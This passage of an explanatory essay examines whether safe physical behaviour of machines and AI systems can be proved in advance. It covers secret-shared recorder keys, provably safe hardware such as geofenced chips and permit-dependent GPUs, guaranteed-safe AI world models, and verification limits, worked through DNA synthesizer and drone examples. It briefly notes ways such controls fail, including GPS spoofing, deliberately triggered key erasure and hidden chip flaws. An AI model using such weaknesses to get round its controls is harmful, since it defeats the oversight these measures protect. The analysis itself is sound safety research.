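Another design keeps detailed recordings but releases them only after an incident. The recorder continuously overwrites old footage and saves the last minute or so when something triggers it. None of the Austin violations involved a collision, so a recorder triggered by crashes would not have saved footage of any of them. The bus cameras worked because a car passing an extended stop sign triggered them, whether or not Waymo's software detected a mistake. For the café, the trigger could be any reading under 60 centimetres, or a customer's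 complaint within a day.

Somebody also has to decide when to open the saved footage. An operator with the only key can refuse to open it, and giving the only key to the verifier means the staff have to trust the verifier not to browse. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, can split a key into three parts so that any two open the file. The operator, the verifier and a representative of the staff could each hold one. The verifier would then need another party's agreement to watch the footage, and the operator couldn't block an investigation that the other two supported. Two of the three could still agree to misuse the footage. The scheme also protects only the encrypted copy, so the staff gain very little if the operator's server holds the same footage unencrypted.

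## Whether safe physical behaviour can be proved in advance

Sensors and recorders provide evidence of what a machine has done. Before anyone switches the machine on, some researchers want a mathematical proof that it can never do certain things.

Formal verification uses logic to work out, from an exact description of a program, what the program will do with every possible input. Testing usually can't cover every input. DNA has four letters, for example, so there are about 10¹²⁰ sequences of 200 letters, and nobody could try a screening program on all of them. A proof can cover them all by showing that the program checks the first position correctly and that, whenever it checks one position correctly, it also checks the next one correctly.

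Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the design of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The method can rule out errors in a design's logic, but not a broken transistor or a torn parachute. A proof about the landing itself would also need a mathematical description of the physical world.

### Hardware that refuses to run

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling AI systems more capable than people. Such a system might find any weakness that exists, so a long record of safe behaviour would be poor evidence. But even a very capable system can't do what is impossible. A proof is also much easier to check than to find, and a program of about 300 lines can check proofs from nearly all of mathematics. Under their plan, AI systems would write programs and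 proofs that those programs are safe, while people would keep control of the specification and the proof checker.

They also claim that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is true of a computer with a finite number of states if the description covers all of them. For a physical machine, the lack of a proof may mean only that the description is incomplete.

To apply proofs to physical actions, Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that checks a proof before it acts, such as a GPU that runs only programs with a valid safety proof. They also suggest devices that enforce a single narrow rule:

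| Device | What a proof could cover | What it would still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Geofenced chip | It stops when its location module reports a place outside the permitted area | The reported location is true |
| Time-limited program | It stops when the hardware's clock reaches the expiry date | The clock is right |
| Chip that needs a steady supply of digital permits | It stops when the permits run out | Nobody else can issue permits |
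| Device that erases its secret keys when opened | It erases them when its tamper sensors react | The sensors react to every way of opening it |

The geofenced chip would use GPS, but other transmitters can imitate the radio signals a GPS receiver uses to calculate its position. Proposals for locating AI chips use reply times, which are harder to fake as long as the key stays inside the chip. An advantage of permits is that a chip cut off from the regulator stops working. If each permit covered a fixed number of operations, the chip would need a counter but not a clock.

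For devices that erase their keys when they detect tampering, Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack. They list this as an open problem and acknowledge that an attacker could trigger the erasure to disable the device.

### A model, a specification and a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to machines that deal with people and weather. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. A "guaranteed safe" system needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. It also needs a proof tool to show that the system meets the specification, or to put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The paper calls this tool a "verifier", meaning a program rather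 than a party to an agreement.

They accept that testing can also support a safety claim. They say that if a car drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is fairly weak evidence, since a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of passing the test. The result may also stop applying if conditions change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars.

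A proof can cover far more situations than a test drive, but it applies only to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a drone's world model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any second, the guaranteed probability of no accident is 99.88% for a 20-minute flight but only about 30% for a thousand such flights. The drone may be much safer than these figures suggest, since the formula counts every error in the model as an accident. The limit on the model's error rate has to come from observing real flights, so the guarantee still depends on measurement.

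The model doesn't have to predict everything. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it include a set of things people might do, and that the proof be required to hold for all of them. They also want monitors to check whether the model's assumptions still hold as the system runs.

### What the model leaves out

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects that this approach only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world well enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

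Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that the assumptions in a world model are at least explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. This is an advantage over relying on a company's private confidence in its product. But the assumptions in a list of possible accidents are explicit too, and with either method they may be false.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories appear to be completely accurate within certain limits, and that a system's specification can require it to stay within them. This answer seems convincing, at least for ordinary machines, since a new theory of gravity is unlikely to change predictions of how a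 drone flies.

Safety is much harder to prove in biology, because nobody can calculate what a new virus would do to a person, even if the laws that govern every molecule in a cell are known. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium engineered to have fewer genes. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, all more complicated than that one, and an infection lasts for days or years.

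A perfect simulation would also need the body's starting state. When scientists at Google and Harvard mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain in 2024, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be derived from physics alone. They propose estimating such facts from data and allowing cautiously for what remains unknown. The resulting guarantee could be sound but useless, because a machine that must refuse anything it can't show to be harmless might refuse nearly every new sequence.

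AI systems have become much better at proving theorems since 2023, as Tegmark and Omohundro expected. This makes proofs easier to find, but it doesn't supply missing measurements of human cells. The size of neural networks is another obstacle. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion weights far too large for formal tools. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree, and would use neural networks to discover methods that ordinary, provable programs then carry out. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example in which software extracted a method for adding numbers from a neural network, and researchers proved that the method worked for all numbers. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such programs can match neural networks at the tasks neural networks do best, which may include recognising a person in a camera image.

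### Whether the machine matches its proof

A proof applies to a design, so a buyer also needs to know that the actual machine was built to that design. Checking this may require taking the machine apart, and because someone could alter it afterwards, inspections have to continue for as long as anyone relies on the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues write that proof certificates would let parties check compliance with very little trust in one another, but this applies only to checking the logic, not the hardware. They also note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

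In 2025, Harack and colleagues found that this problem is especially serious for advanced chips. Nobody can feasibly check the entire structure of such a chip once it is made, and the techniques that might do so would destroy the chip. A GPU that provably refuses unsafe programs might therefore be impossible to tell apart from one with a hidden flaw.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about simple devices placed outside the AI chip, for example in network equipment. These don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival states could produce them together in an older type of factory. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months to design and install, whereas new features inside AI chips would take years to spread. Their scheme still assumes that both sides inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously.

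These findings support the critics on GPUs, but they also support the main reply to the critics, that narrow properties of purpose-built devices are much easier to prove than general safety. Dalrymple and colleagues call these properties "low-hanging fruit". Their examples include a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials and a DNA synthesizer that can't make certain pathogens.

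### A DNA synthesizer

A narrow safety claim about a DNA synthesizer, a machine that builds DNA molecules to order, is that it never makes any sequence on an agreed list of banned sequences. A proof could show that, for every possible order, the control program starts synthesis only after comparing the whole sequence with the list and finding no match. It could also show that the program accepts changes to the list only if they carry the regulator's digital signature.

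The proof can't show that the machine is running this program, or that the DNA it makes matches the order. A verifier would need seals and inspections to confirm that nobody had replaced the controller. The verifier could check the DNA by sequencing a random sample and comparing the results with the logged orders.

Biologists have to decide what belongs on the list. If they left out a dangerous sequence, the machine would make it, and the proof would still be correct.

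The broader claim is that the machine makes nothing harmful. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine synthesizers that operate only with a proof of safety, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system that would verify, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. That figure is hardly a forecast, but the objection is sound, because no sensor or proof can yet replace the missing knowledge of what an unfamiliar sequence does in the body. The objection is much weaker against the narrow claim, which only requires comparing letters.

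### A delivery drone

A drone's movements are far easier to calculate than a virus's effects. Suppose a delivery drone must not cross a boundary. It flies at up to 15 metres per second, reacts within 0.2 seconds and measures its position to within 3 metres. Braking slows it by at least 5 metres per second every second. It travels at most 3 metres before reacting and 22.5 metres while braking (15² / (2 × 5)). With 3 metres added for the position error, the drone can't cross the boundary if it always brakes when its estimated distance from the boundary falls to 28.5 metres.

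This calculation is a small proof, and a longer one could show that the flight software follows the braking rule in every case. But all the numbers are claims about the physical world, which could be wrong even if the proof contains no mistake. If a tailwind reduced the braking to 4 metres per second every second, the drone could overshoot the boundary by 5.6 metres.

An onboard monitor could measure braking and lower the speed limit when the wind picks up. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a simpler backup system that takes over when the model's assumptions fail, since switching off the main controller can be dangerous. A drone's backup would have to be able to land it.

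It is harder to prove a claim about people, such as that the drone will always have stopped before anyone comes within 5 metres. The model could allow people to run in any direction at up to 8 metres a second, which is a fast sprint. The drone needs up to 3.2 seconds to stop, long enough for a person to run almost 26 metres towards it. Including its own stopping distance and the same 3-metre error, the drone would have to detect everyone within about 59 metres. If it flew at 2 metres a second, about 14 metres would be enough. A guarantee that allows for anything people might do could therefore force the drone to fly very slowly near them.

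Even then, the drone has to detect the people. Nobody has an exact definition of how a person looks to a camera, so a proof can't easily cover detection. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can still define safety for the whole vehicle, in terms of distances and collisions. Tests would have to measure how often the camera software misses people, and a general accuracy figure can hide a high miss rate, as it did for Hoxha and colleagues' traffic monitor.

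A proof could therefore cover how the drone's software responds to its readings. The drone still depends on its sensors and maintenance to get correct readings and to brake as well as the model assumes.

### Devices that leave the inspected site

Harack and colleagues rated how well states could verify various agreements today and after five years of serious effort. For rules on computation in data centres, the ratings were "no" today and "yes" after five years. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, the ratings were "very limited" today and "limited" after five years. Harack and colleagues attribute the poor prospects for verifying rules on weapons and other sensitive mobile devices to technical limits combined with political sensitivity.

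A comparison with their data-centre scheme suggests some of the technical limits. In a data centre, inspectors can watch the hardware continuously and check the computations later. They can't watch a drone once it flies away, and somebody could modify it before they see it again. Running its software again on the recorded camera images could confirm that the approved program gave the commands, but it couldn't confirm that the images were genuine or show where the drone went.

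Harack and colleagues recommend research on data centres in containers, which a military could move to undisclosed places while monitoring continued. The monitoring equipment could travel with the chips because the rules would concern the computations inside the container. Weapons pose a problem beyond movement, because the most important rules for them concern what they do to people and objects outside.

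Verifying weapons is politically difficult because the evidence is a military secret. Inspecting a weapon's computer might reveal how to defeat the weapon, and tracking the weapon continuously would reveal where it is. States can keep AI data centres away from their most sensitive equipment, as Harack and colleagues advise, but they can't do the same with a weapon's computer, because it is part of that equipment.

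Delivery drones are an easier case, because their routes needn't be secret and they return to a depot. A regulator could inspect the sealed flight computers there and rely on a proof about their software between inspections. The regulator would still need radar or a camera on the ground to find out whether a drone stayed on its side of the boundary on a windy day.
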